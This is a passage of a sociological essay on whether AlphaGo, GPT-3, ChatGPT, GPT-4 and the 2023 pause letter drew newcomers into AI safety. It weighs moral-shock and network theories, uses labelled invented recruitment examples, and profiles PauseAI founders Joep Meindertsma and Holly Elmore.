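*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk, if advanced AI developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates tended to rise more among people who had been less familiar with the subject. The audience had chosen to attend and started from a median of 50%, so they were probably not typical, and giving a higher estimate is not the same as taking a first action for the cause. But the results suggest that a good explanation can change newcomers' opinions in one evening, without any new demonstration of AI capability.

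### When the builders raise the alarm

Blame is harder to establish than surprise. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports on 400 news sentences that touched on danger, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after, which two people coded by hand. One coder judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other coder's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The increase seems to have come from particular abuses such as fraud, so it is weak evidence about fear of extinction. It also does not show whom readers blamed, because "AI" is not a person or a company.

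Goodwin and Jasper quote William Gamson on the need for "concreteness in the target", even if activists pick the wrong target. Firms sometimes have a reason to blame the machine. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which claimed its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own behaviour.

The executives of AI companies complicate matters further because they voice the alarm themselves, as if the owner of a power station had publicly warned of meltdowns in the year before an accident. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) observes that, in the news coverage, inventors and CEOs did not trust their own products not to harm society.

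Such a warning could plausibly discourage people from joining or push them to join. An executive who sounds worried may seem to be dealing with the problem already, so the listener leaves it to him. But an executive who thinks his product might kill millions and builds it anyway has, by his own account, done something worse than a careless reactor operator. At least one activist, Guido Reichstadter, held a worried company responsible when he went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its development of AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would have to ask both recruits and equally worried people who did not join whom they blame.

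### Is it a moral panic?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes the public reaction as a moral panic, in which outrage at a supposed threat to society's values far exceeds the actual harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, the media exaggerate a fairly minor incident, public figures denounce the people they hold responsible (usually members of a marginalised group), experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in controls that often outlast the panic.

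Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI version is inverted, because the alarm comes mainly from the chief executives, senior scientists and investors of the leading AI companies. They say it serves as advertising, since a technology that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful. They think it also diverts attention from pollution, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and may justify costly rules that big companies can afford and small competitors can't.

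There is something in this. Companies do benefit when investors believe that their products will change the world. But as an account of AI safety it fits only partly, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had founded their organisations long before ChatGPT was on sale. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which is an odd request for an advertising campaign. (A critic could answer that the letter still told everyone how powerful GPT-4 was.)

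A bigger difficulty is comparing the reaction with actual harm. A sociologist can check newspaper reports of a crime wave against police records, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that people only predict. Whether the reaction is excessive depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the two sides disagree about that.

An exaggerated fear can recruit strangers just as a justified one can, so researchers can infer less about recruitment from the label than it seems. The label does give them a good reason to also record how long newcomers stay. If the alarm depends on headlines, many newcomers should drift away when the headlines stop.

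### Who counts as a stranger?

Suppose that membership of AI safety groups grows after a capability jump. To see whether the growth came from strangers, a researcher has to sort the newcomers by the contact they had with the field before the event. Four classes seem to be enough:

- People with a personal tie knew somebody active in AI safety, such as a friend, colleague or teacher.
- People with an organisational tie belonged to a connected group, such as a university effective altruism society, but did not personally know anyone active in AI safety.
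- Readers knew the arguments from books, articles or forums and had no link to anyone involved.
- Strangers had no contact of any kind.

Someone who fits more than one class goes in whichever comes first on the list. Personal and organisational ties often go together, but they are kept separate because their effects may differ. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006), a study of a solidarity group in the Central America campaign, confirmed that relationships mattered for risky activism but raised doubts about whether organisational ties did anything that other ties did not.

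Readers should be counted separately because reading can do part of what a network does. Passy and Giugni, in *Social Networks and Individual Perceptions*, distinguish three functions of networks: they connect people to an opportunity to take part, familiarise them with the issue, and shape their decision to become involved. A book like *Superintelligence* can familiarise a reader thoroughly with the issue, but it can't connect her to a meeting. If most of the newcomers after an event are readers, the event probably gave people who already agreed a reason to act, which is not what Jasper claimed about strangers.

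Someone who has never heard of AI safety may try ChatGPT, become worried, and go to a first meeting because a flatmate joined the week before. Under the rules above, this person is a stranger because the tie formed after the event, even though they came through someone they knew. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*, treat networks as channels through which behaviour can spread from one person to another, so a survey should separately record how each recruit heard of the first meeting and whether anybody asked them to come.

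### Dates, baselines and people who stayed away

Each recruit's record needs at least the date of first contact with anyone in the field and the date of the first act, such as attending a meeting or applying for a job. If the date of first contact is missing, a friendship that began at a meeting can look like the reason for going to it. Researchers may also credit an event with recruiting people who had joined before it if they don't know when those people first acted.

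The researcher also needs a baseline that starts well before the event. In West Germany, anti-nuclear protest began to rise in 1985, the year before the Chernobyl explosion, mainly because of a plan to build a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. A demonstration against the plant drew 80,000 people less than a month before the explosion. Anyone who compared the summer of 1986 with 1984 would have credited Chernobyl with growth that was already under way. Koopmans and Duyvendak avoided this mistake because their newspaper counts went back years, and they also had other countries to compare.

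Comparing countries is harder in the case of ChatGPT, which became available across much of the world almost at once. It might be more practical to compare AI safety with another cause that recruits from the same circles, such as pandemic prevention. If both causes grew equally in the same months, a new grant or a general expansion of effective altruism is a better explanation than ChatGPT.

Comparing recruits with people who did not join is just as important. Doug McAdam did this well in his study of Freedom Summer, using the application forms of 720 people who went to Mississippi and 241 who applied but never went. The people who went belonged to more organisations, had been more active in civil rights, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. Both groups had cared enough to apply, so differences in sympathy are less likely to explain the result. Applicants filled in the forms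 before the project began, so their memories of that summer could not have affected their answers. But because the study compared only applicants, it cannot show who was moved to apply in the first place. A study of AI safety could compare people who joined a course or protest with those who signed up but didn't appear, and with a sample of the wider public.

Records of individuals can show whether a group's average opinion changed because people changed their minds or because different people joined. Discussion of ChatGPT on Twitter became more critical over ChatGPT's first two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed about 3.8 million tweets from 1.6 million users and found that the change came mainly from more sceptical people entering the discussion later. Programmers tended to arrive early and enthusiastic, while people in writing jobs arrived later and with more doubts. Similarly,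 a rise in worry among members of a movement may come from worried newcomers or from existing members becoming more worried, and only the newcomers are recruits.

### How people remember joining

The simplest method would be to ask people what made them join, but they will probably overstate the role of dramatic turning points, even if they answer honestly.

One reason is that a famous event is easier to remember and date than three years of occasional reading or a dozen conversations with a friend. Asking "What made you get involved?" also prompts people to name a single cause, and "I saw GPT-4 and couldn't sleep" makes a better answer than a list of podcasts. It also sounds more independent than admitting that they went along with a boyfriend. New members hear how others joined and may learn to tell their own stories similarly. Sociologists have long noticed something like this among religious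 converts, who often reinterpret their earlier lives in light of their new faith.

Corey Lee Wrenn's memory of the pigs' heads may be accurate, but readers cannot tell from the story alone whether it is, or how many other children saw the same programme and soon forgot it.

Researchers can fix some of this. An interviewer can ask for a history of contacts and dates before mentioning any event. Old application forms, emails and forum posts can show what people were worried about at the time. Researchers could also count recruits whose explanation is impossible, such as those who credit ChatGPT but applied for their first workshop in the summer before its release. If there are many, the other accounts deserve less trust too.

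### Two invented examples

The figures in both examples are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples leave out readers, so everybody either has a tie to AI safety or is a stranger.

In the first, a group normally gains 10 members a month, 4 of them strangers. After a capability jump it gains 40 in a month, 20 of them strangers. About 4 of those 20 would have come anyway, so the event can be credited with about 16 strangers, or about 53% of the 30 extra members. The share of strangers among new members rose only from 40% to 50%, but this understates the change, because five times as many strangers joined as before.

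This calculation depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the group was already growing and would have gained 20 members that month without the event, including 8 strangers. The event then accounts for at most 20 extra members, 12 of them strangers.

The second example shows that ties can strongly predict who joins even when half the recruits are strangers. Suppose that in a population of one million, 1%, or 10,000 people, have a tie to AI safety, and that the movement recruits 200 people, half of them with a tie. The 100 recruits with ties came from 10,000 people, a rate of 1 in 100, while the 100 strangers came from 990,000, a rate of 1 in 9,900. People with a tie were therefore 99 times as likely to join.

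The result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which nobody has measured. If 10% of the population had ties, the ratio would be 9. The result also doesn't prove that the ties caused the recruitment, because people who know AI researchers may already be unusually interested in AI.

The two examples could describe the same event. If 1% of the population has ties in the first example too, people with ties were about 149 times as likely as strangers to join in an ordinary month, when they made up 6 of the 10 recruits, and 99 times as likely in the month after the event. This drop would be decent evidence for Jasper, because it means the event raised the joining rate proportionally more among strangers than among people with ties. But knowing somebody would still have made an enormous difference that month.

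## Whom did AlphaGo and GPT-3 bring into AI safety?

AlphaGo surprised people in two stages. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. In March it beat Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. Most AI researchers had thought that close to a decade could pass before a program beat some of the best players in the world, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016). Less than two years before the Seoul match, Nick Bostrom had suggested in *Superintelligence* that a program might beat the world champion in about ten years if Go programs kept improving at their recent rate.

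AlphaGo's success did not astonish everyone. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published the day before the Lee match, noted that experts generally agreed the win over Fan Hui was a milestone. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of what they had expected, and he and others had publicly called the gloomier forecasts unjustified. *Social networks and inference about unknown events* (Bae, Cha and colleagues, 2017) found that people with loosely connected acquaintances predicted the first game against Lee more accurately than people in close-knit circles.

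Google, which owned DeepMind, reported at the time that tens of millions of people in China had watched live streams of AlphaGo's match, and that a hashtag about it had drawn 200 million page views on the social network Weibo. Ten years later DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), put the audience at over 200 million people. These are the company's own figures, but few demonstrations of AI had reached nearly as many people.

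### A shock that made South Korea build more AI

South Koreans took the result hard. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, a Go correspondent described a gloomy night when many people drank. The phrase "AlphaGo shock" caught on, and Maeng (2018) studied the buzzword itself in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*.

Two days after the match, the South Korean government announced plans to invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. President Park Geun-hye credited the shock with persuading the country of AI's importance "before it is too late". The complaint was that South Korea had fallen behind, so the remedy was to build more AI, which shows that a sudden event can move people to act without moving them towards AI safety.

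Some people did fear the technology itself. *Us vs. Them*, a 2017 study of how people experienced the match, drew on interviews with 22 of them. They spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", comparable to a human, and dreaded that it would come back to them as a potential existential threat. This is probably the best evidence that the match could make ordinary viewers think about the danger that concerns AI safety researchers. But the study covers the feelings of a very small sample and does not report that anyone joined a movement or organization.

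AlphaGo's win clearly passes two of the five tests for a shocking event, because most people didn't expect it and a great many saw it. It does poorly on the others. Lee had agreed to play, so there was no obvious wrong. Everyone knew who had built the program, but many people admired DeepMind for it. Hardly anybody except professional Go players was worse off. Lee had a better claim to a grievance than almost anyone, but he didn't start a campaign. He retired in 2019, explaining that even the best human player now faced an opponent that could not be defeated.

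### How people in AI safety read the match

Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the January announcement of AlphaGo as a sign that little time might be left. In a comment that user-inactivated copied to the discussion site Hubski, he wrote that this had not been true of robotic cars or of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

His reason was that AlphaGo's methods looked fairly general. Deep Blue had mostly shown that a machine could play chess using techniques that didn't carry over to other problems, whereas DeepMind had used learning methods similar to those it had already applied to dozens of Atari video games. During the match, Yudkowsky (2016) added in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the program had needed only about five months to go from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee. He also thought one company had leapt ahead of everyone else, as he had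 predicted in a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game by playing strangely, he attached a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written.

Others in the field drew milder conclusions. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, that general AI might be fewer breakthroughs away than people had believed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had been warning about AI for some time, pointed out that AlphaGo's design contained nothing radically new. He had expected a program would need to break the Go board into parts and analyse them separately, as people do. AlphaGo managed without this, so the old techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought. He also said he was glad the score wasn't 5–0.

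All three were already insiders, and the match changed how urgent the problem seemed to them or how they argued for it. On the day of the third game, Le Roux (2016) reported in *Rise of the Machines* that experts saw the win as a reason to keep AI under human control. A newspaper reader could therefore have come across the safety argument in coverage of the match, but would still have needed to take it seriously and find someone to contact.

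Trust in the person interpreting the event also seems to have mattered. On LessWrong, one critic complained that members were changing their minds because of a Facebook post by Yudkowsky while ignoring the experts. Another member replied that Yudkowsky had made a good argument and that it was reasonable to consider it. Either way, these readers learned what the match meant from a writer they already followed, much as churchgoers in the 1980s learned about Central America from missionaries.

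Most AI researchers remained fairly calm. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports when 80 specialists expected superintelligence to arrive. None chose the next ten years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat, but Russell had also answered "more than 25 years", so a distant date did not necessarily mean a lack of worry. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a larger survey of machine learning researchers that year, in which two thirds called the risk problem that Russell had set out at least moderately important. Without answers to the same question from 2015, it is impossible to say whether AlphaGo influenced this result.

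### The argument that there is no fire alarm

If moral shocks recruit people to AI safety as they did to the campaign against animal experiments, a sufficiently dramatic demonstration of AI should bring people in. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, October 2017) argued instead that no demonstration would settle the matter before it was too late, so anyone waiting for one would wait for ever.

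Yudkowsky started from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it. He thought each participant was afraid of looking panicky and took the others' calm faces as a sign that all was well.

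He argued that a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge: everyone knows there may be a fire, and knows that everyone else knows. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but the alarm makes it socially safe to leave. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), he expected only smoke and no alarm, because after any achievement someone could reasonably say that the task had turned out to be easier than expected. He included AlphaGo among these achievements, although he had called it a sign of short timelines the year before. He still thought that its methods were fairly general, but he now wrote that nobody, himself included, knew whether a computer's win at Go was a reliable sign that AGI was ten years away.

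The rest of the essay argues that experts would not sound the alarm either, because they judge the distance to a breakthrough by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and frontier work always feels hard. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. At a conference where famous researchers were agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

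Yudkowsky also cited the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group was asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same thing, and gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years. Yudkowsky took this gap as a sign that the respondents had no real model of the future. A commenter on LessWrong suggested instead that the second group, who first had to date the automation of several particular jobs, may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent with those answers.

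*Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) is the most thorough reply, written by Katja Grace, who led that survey. Grace agreed that embarrassment probably makes people react too slowly, but doubted that people escape danger by waiting for alarms, since they often ignore real ones. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the person sitting with actors still did not leave. Society has taken precautions against climate change, ozone depletion and genetic engineering without any one moment when worry became respectable. Evidence accumulated, discussion grew, and a few people accepted the embarrassment of speaking early, which made it easier for others to speak.

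One reader objected that this process has a poor record, citing Covid-19 and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. That is a fair criticism of Grace's optimism, but it doesn't show that an alarm would have helped. If Yudkowsky is right, each capability jump should start another inconclusive argument, whereas Grace's view implies that participation in AI safety should rise gradually, with each event contributing a little.

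Neither position rules out a moral shock in Jasper's sense, because a person can be outraged in private. In the smoke experiment, people were less likely to report the smoke when their companions stayed calm, so a stranger who learns the news alone may be easier to alarm than a researcher surrounded by unworried colleagues. Social ties should help recruitment only if they are to people who are already worried.

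Readers' replies to the essay provide a little evidence. One reader had kept a private list of things that would happen shortly before the end, including AI winning at Go, and became "far more worried" when it did. This person was clearly already a reader or an insider. Another had still been waiting for warning signs when the essay's argument persuaded them to stop waiting. A third broadly accepted the point about alarms but kept working on AI applications, mainly because that was the job she could do.

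### GPT-3 and scaling

GPT-3 was less of a spectacle than AlphaGo, and its significance was easier to miss. It is a language model, a program that learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. The two models worked in largely the same way, so GPT-3 was mostly a test of the effect of size.

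Researchers already had a reason to expect something from size. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. If *N* is the number of parameters and *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, then, as long as there is enough data and training,

loss ≈ (*N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

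By this formula, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 16%. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which should cut the loss by about 30%. The loss follows a similar curve for the amount of text, falling by about 20% with ten times as much. These regularities are called scaling laws, and "scaling" means making progress by increasing quantities such as parameters and text.

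GPT-3 was striking because useful abilities came with a 30% fall in prediction error, although nobody had trained the model for them specifically. Shown a few worked examples, it could translate, answer questions and do simple sums. A version with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, while the full model got essentially all of them right.

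For someone who had followed the field, this removed a reason for thinking that AGI was far off. Nobody can predict when the next new idea will come, but if progress depends on size, a company can pay for it. In July 2020 the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued on LessWrong that large companies could soon pay for projects a hundred times bigger than GPT-3, which by outside estimates had cost only a few million dollars to train. This gave people a definite reason to bring their forecasts forward, although a sceptic could reply that a smooth fall in loss doesn't show which abilities will appear, or whether size alone will ever be enough.

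Being alarmed by GPT-3 also required background knowledge. Someone who had never used GPT-2 would have seen a program that wrote fluently and sometimes produced nonsense. To be alarmed, they had to know how much worse GPT-2 was and how little had changed apart from the model's size.

GPT-3 does worse than AlphaGo on the five tests. It was only partly unexpected, because the scaling laws had come out four months earlier. Few people saw it at first, because OpenAI published a long technical paper and then let people apply for access through a waiting list. The paper appeared on 28 May 2020, three days after the murder of George Floyd, which millions of Americans were protesting within weeks. OpenAI was easy to identify as the maker, but GPT-3 had taken nothing away from most people, and a clever text generator gave them little reason for moral outrage.

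### The people whose routes are on record

Few first-person accounts describe how people entered AI safety before late 2022. The most useful set comes from 2022 interviews with eleven researchers who had made their careers in or near the field. None of the short summaries of their paths mentions AlphaGo or GPT-3.

Sorted by the contact they had before their first work on safety, most of the eleven were readers:

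| Prior contact | Number | How they came in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal tie | 1 | An acquaintance suggested AI to Dan Hendrycks in his first year at college |
| Organisational tie | 1 | Stephen Casper belonged to a university effective altruism club, then read *Superintelligence* |
| Reader | 8 | Justin Shovelain was reading a mailing list on the subject around 2003; Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017; others read LessWrong or careers advice |
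| Closest to a stranger | 1 | Vael Gates, a neuroscience student at Berkeley, met the subject through a research centre there |

This sorting is approximate because the summaries do not list everyone a person knew. A reader may have had a worried friend who never came up in the interview.

The account of Ondrej Bajgar, one of the readers, shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of a single event. He became convinced that AI would be hugely important after reading a popular article, and took a job in machine learning. At the big conferences, he gradually came to worry that the field was moving fast while few people were thinking about the long-term effects. AlphaGo may well have been part of what he noticed, but he describes a slow change.

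Another newcomer to the subject asked people on an introductory AI safety course what had first convinced them. Three of them had previously worked in machine learning or data science, and all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

These samples are tiny and include only people who stayed long enough to be interviewed. If one researcher in ten had entered because of a particular event, a random sample of eleven would still miss all of them about 31% of the time. The eleven here were not a random sample, and at least two had begun working on safety before the Lee match, so neither event could have recruited those two.

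The larger surveys do not fill the gap. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes one from early 2021, in which the organisation AI Safety Support asked people what they needed and what was stopping them from working on safety, rather than what had drawn them in. The organiser estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. She also recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% had wanted help that they didn't know already existed. Residents near Three Mile Island had a similar problem when they failed to find a group.

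The evidence so far fits the hypothesis that AlphaGo and GPT-3 mainly intensified the commitment of insiders and readers, as *Bowers v. Hardwick* did among the already organised people whom Deborah Gould studied. Some evidence counts against it. A machine learning professor who had worked on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) since before GPT-3 recalls a marked change from 2021, and more so in 2022. Professors who had been in AI for as long or longer, but were new to AI safety, began to ask this professor, who was already known for safety work, what they should do about the risk of human extinction.

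Even there, GPT-3 does not look like a moral shock. The professor remembers that interest in alignment surged from 2020 because alignment methods helped draw out abilities that were hard to get from the new models. Serious worry about extinction spread later, after other models and two years of discussion. This is closer to Grace's account of gradual persuasion than to a sudden event that sends strangers looking for a movement.

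GPT-3 had not made most AI researchers aware of AI safety by 2022, either. Gates interviewed nearly 100 of them that year, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. If most AI researchers did not know the term, GPT-3 had probably recruited few people outside the field.

Exceptions may be most likely at EleutherAI, an online group that a few programmers started in July 2020 to build a free equivalent of GPT-3. Anyone could join, and some members worked on alignment, so a stranger who admired GPT-3 could have ended up working on safety. But joining a project to copy a model is not recruitment to AI safety, and only records of what members did next would show how many moved into safety work.

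### A book, a conference and new money

AI safety was already growing before AlphaGo played anyone famous, for reasons that are easy to date.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 2014 | Bostrom published *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial; Elon Musk gave $10 million |
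| July 2015 | The institute awarded grants to 37 research teams |
| January–March 2016 | DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, and AlphaGo beat Lee |
| August 2016 | Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI |
| May 2020 | OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper |

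AlphaGo cannot have caused anything in the first three rows. The book gave newcomers a long, serious statement of the argument. The conference and the letter made the subject more respectable among AI researchers, which is roughly what Grace would expect early speakers to achieve. The grants paid people to work on AI safety. Comparing the field in 2013 and 2017 and crediting AlphaGo with the growth would be the mistake that Koopmans and Duyvendak avoided with Chernobyl.

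The later rows are harder to interpret. The Berkeley centre opened five months after the match, but Russell had been speaking about the risks since at least 2014, and Open Philanthropy had published an investigation of the subject in 2015. AlphaGo may have made the grant feel more urgent, but it is much less likely to have been the original reason.

The careers of Ramana Kumar and Gates show how the money helped bring people into the field. Kumar had been reading LessWrong since its early days and applied to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He met collaborators there, and one of their projects received a Future of Life Institute grant. DeepMind was setting up a safety team around that time, and he later joined it. Gates found the field through the Berkeley centre. Both cases fit McCarthy and Zald's argument, since in each an organisation had the means to turn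 an interested person into a participant.

The book is a more complicated rival explanation, because people kept reading it after the match. Turner started it in 2017, the year after AlphaGo's win. The match could have led some people to read the book, which they would then truthfully name when asked what convinced them. There is no sign of this among the eleven, but a question about influential reading is not designed to detect it.

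GPT-3's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of money. AI safety funding and introductory courses both grew considerably in 2021 and 2022, so a rise in newcomers after May 2020 could reflect more places being on offer.

Old application forms could separate some of these causes. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions that the institute helped run that year's AI Summer Fellows Program, a training scheme for potential researchers. If MIRI kept the forms for its summer programmes from 2015 onwards, they could show whether applications jumped in the spring of 2016, and whether the extra applicants mentioned Go or had already read Bostrom.

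## Whom did ChatGPT and GPT-4 bring into AI safety?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the eleven weeks after GPT-4's release, thousands of people signed a call for a pause in AI development, a pioneer of the technology left Google to warn about it, and small groups began to protest outside AI companies. Someone who joined AI safety that spring could truthfully have named several of these events as reasons for joining.

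| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI released GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause (most news coverage came a week later) |
| 29 March | Time magazine published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt |
| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google |
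| 23 May | PauseAI held its first protest, in Brussels |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war |

The extinction statement cannot have led to the first PauseAI protest, which took place a week earlier. Hinton's announcement probably didn't prompt the group's founding either. PauseAI's *About Us* dates the founding to May 2023, but *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported on 24 May that the group had started a month earlier, which would be before Hinton spoke.

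The effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter are much harder to separate, because the two came eight days apart. Monthly counts of new members are too coarse to distinguish them, so most of the evidence has to come from what people did and when.

### Two releases and a letter

ChatGPT reached far more people than GPT-4 did at first. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. But OpenAI had built it on a descendant of GPT-3, and many researchers found its popularity more surprising than its abilities.

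GPT-4 was initially available mainly to paying subscribers, but those who had used ChatGPT all winter could compare the two directly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. Later researchers thought the GPT-4 figure overstated its performance. People who had found ChatGPT's mistakes reassuring could see that GPT-4, released less than four months later, no longer made many of them.

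Experts were surprised as well, but they changed their minds much more about how soon advanced AI would come than about how dangerous it would be. In AI Impacts' survey of machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in autumn 2023, the date had moved to 2047. In both surveys, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

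The letter gave people an obvious complaint, which neither release had done. It described AI laboratories as in an "out-of-control race", identified who should stop, and made a specific demand. If a moral shock needs a wrong and somebody to blame, the letter supplied both to readers who might otherwise have been only amazed or uneasy.

Some politicians responded to the same mixture of events. In an open letter that April (European Parliament, 2023), members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's AI Act wrote that public access to powerful AI, along with a year of rapid improvement, had prompted them to reflect on their work. They were already legislating on AI, so this was a change in their priorities.

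People in AI safety had a term for moments like this, "risk awareness moments". *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines one as a point after which the relevant audiences, mainly people in laboratories and governments and perhaps the public, are so concerned about extreme risks that extreme measures become possible. Spring 2023 might have met this definition even if nobody new had joined AI safety, so the concept doesn't help much in studying recruitment.

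### The founder of PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma was 31 and ran a small software firm in the Dutch city of Utrecht when he founded PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. He put his job on hold to work on it. Accounts differ on which model prompted him to act, so he is a less clear example of someone shocked into activism by a new model than he first seems.

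In the Wired article *Safety First*, Meaker (2023) traced Meindertsma's worry to the rapid growth of AI after ChatGPT came out. Volpicelli also named ChatGPT. But on the Clearer Thinking podcast *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), Meindertsma himself placed the change around the launch of GPT-4 and also mentioned GPT-3.

These accounts are compatible if ChatGPT revived Meindertsma's interest and GPT-4 made the danger feel personal. They still show why a researcher should be careful with a recruit's one-line explanation. Volpicelli wrote that Meindertsma jumped into action when ChatGPT was released, but by the dates in Volpicelli's article, he started the group about five months later. GPT-4, the letter and Yudkowsky's article all came out during those five months.

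Meindertsma was also already familiar with AI risk. He first became preoccupied with it after listening to a talk by Nick Bostrom. He told Clearer Thinking that for about seven years he then thought of it as an interesting, abstract problem that other people would fix. (Meaker wrote that he had been interested in AI for a couple of years.) Around GPT-4's launch he began to believe that it could happen in his own lifetime, and he cried every few days for about two months.

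It is less clear whom Meindertsma knew. He recalled feeling that everybody around him was crazy, because people who accepted that the risk was real did not behave as if it were. This suggests that his close friends were not activists. But Ruben Dieleman, one of those who stood with him in Brussels, worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation concerned with threats to humanity's survival. If the two had met before that spring, Meindertsma had a prior tie. Based on his public statements, he fits best as a reader.

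His case partly fits Jasper's theory. A sudden change in how he saw the world led him to act, apparently without a friend in the movement who recruited him. But he described what he felt as grief, similar to accepting a dangerous diagnosis, and Jasper's concept requires outrage. He also had to start PauseAI himself, so he could not have followed a friend into a group like it. Founders are therefore a poor test of whether personal ties matter to recruits.

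GPT-4 mattered more to PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, than the letter did, but Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the letter inspired the group's name. The letter also gave him a demand he could extend, from a six-month pause to one lasting as long as it takes to make AI safe.

### Holly Elmore and the letter

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, credits the letter and the polls that followed it with leading her to work on AI safety. In an interview with The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says she had encountered AI safety through effective altruism over the previous ten years but did not work on it until April 2023.

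Elmore explains the delay by saying that people in AI safety had assumed the public would never understand the issue and politicians would think them crazy. Polls after the letter showed wide support for regulating AI. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile published by the Future of Life Institute, she writes that she then saw a role for herself that nobody was trying to fill. She has also said that she took the word "pause" from the letter.

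Unlike Meindertsma, who learned that the danger might be closer than he had thought, Elmore was moved that April by learning that other people might listen. That was closer to good news than to a moral shock. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the term "cognitive liberation" for a similar change in the civil rights movement, in which people who already had a grievance came to believe that they could do something about it.

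In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* she calls herself a leader in effective altruism for a decade before PauseAI. When she applied for money in July 2023 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, she described organising Harvard's effective altruism group from 2014 to 2020. She had since researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close links to the movement, and had come to doubt that this was a promising cause. Once people could discuss a pause in AI development publicly, she was "ready to pivot".

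So the letter reached an experienced organiser who already knew the arguments and many of the people, and wanted a new cause. It still seems to have changed what she did. She might have moved into AI safety anyway, but she describes a strategy that she and others had previously dismissed. In this she resembles the gay and lesbian activists after *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

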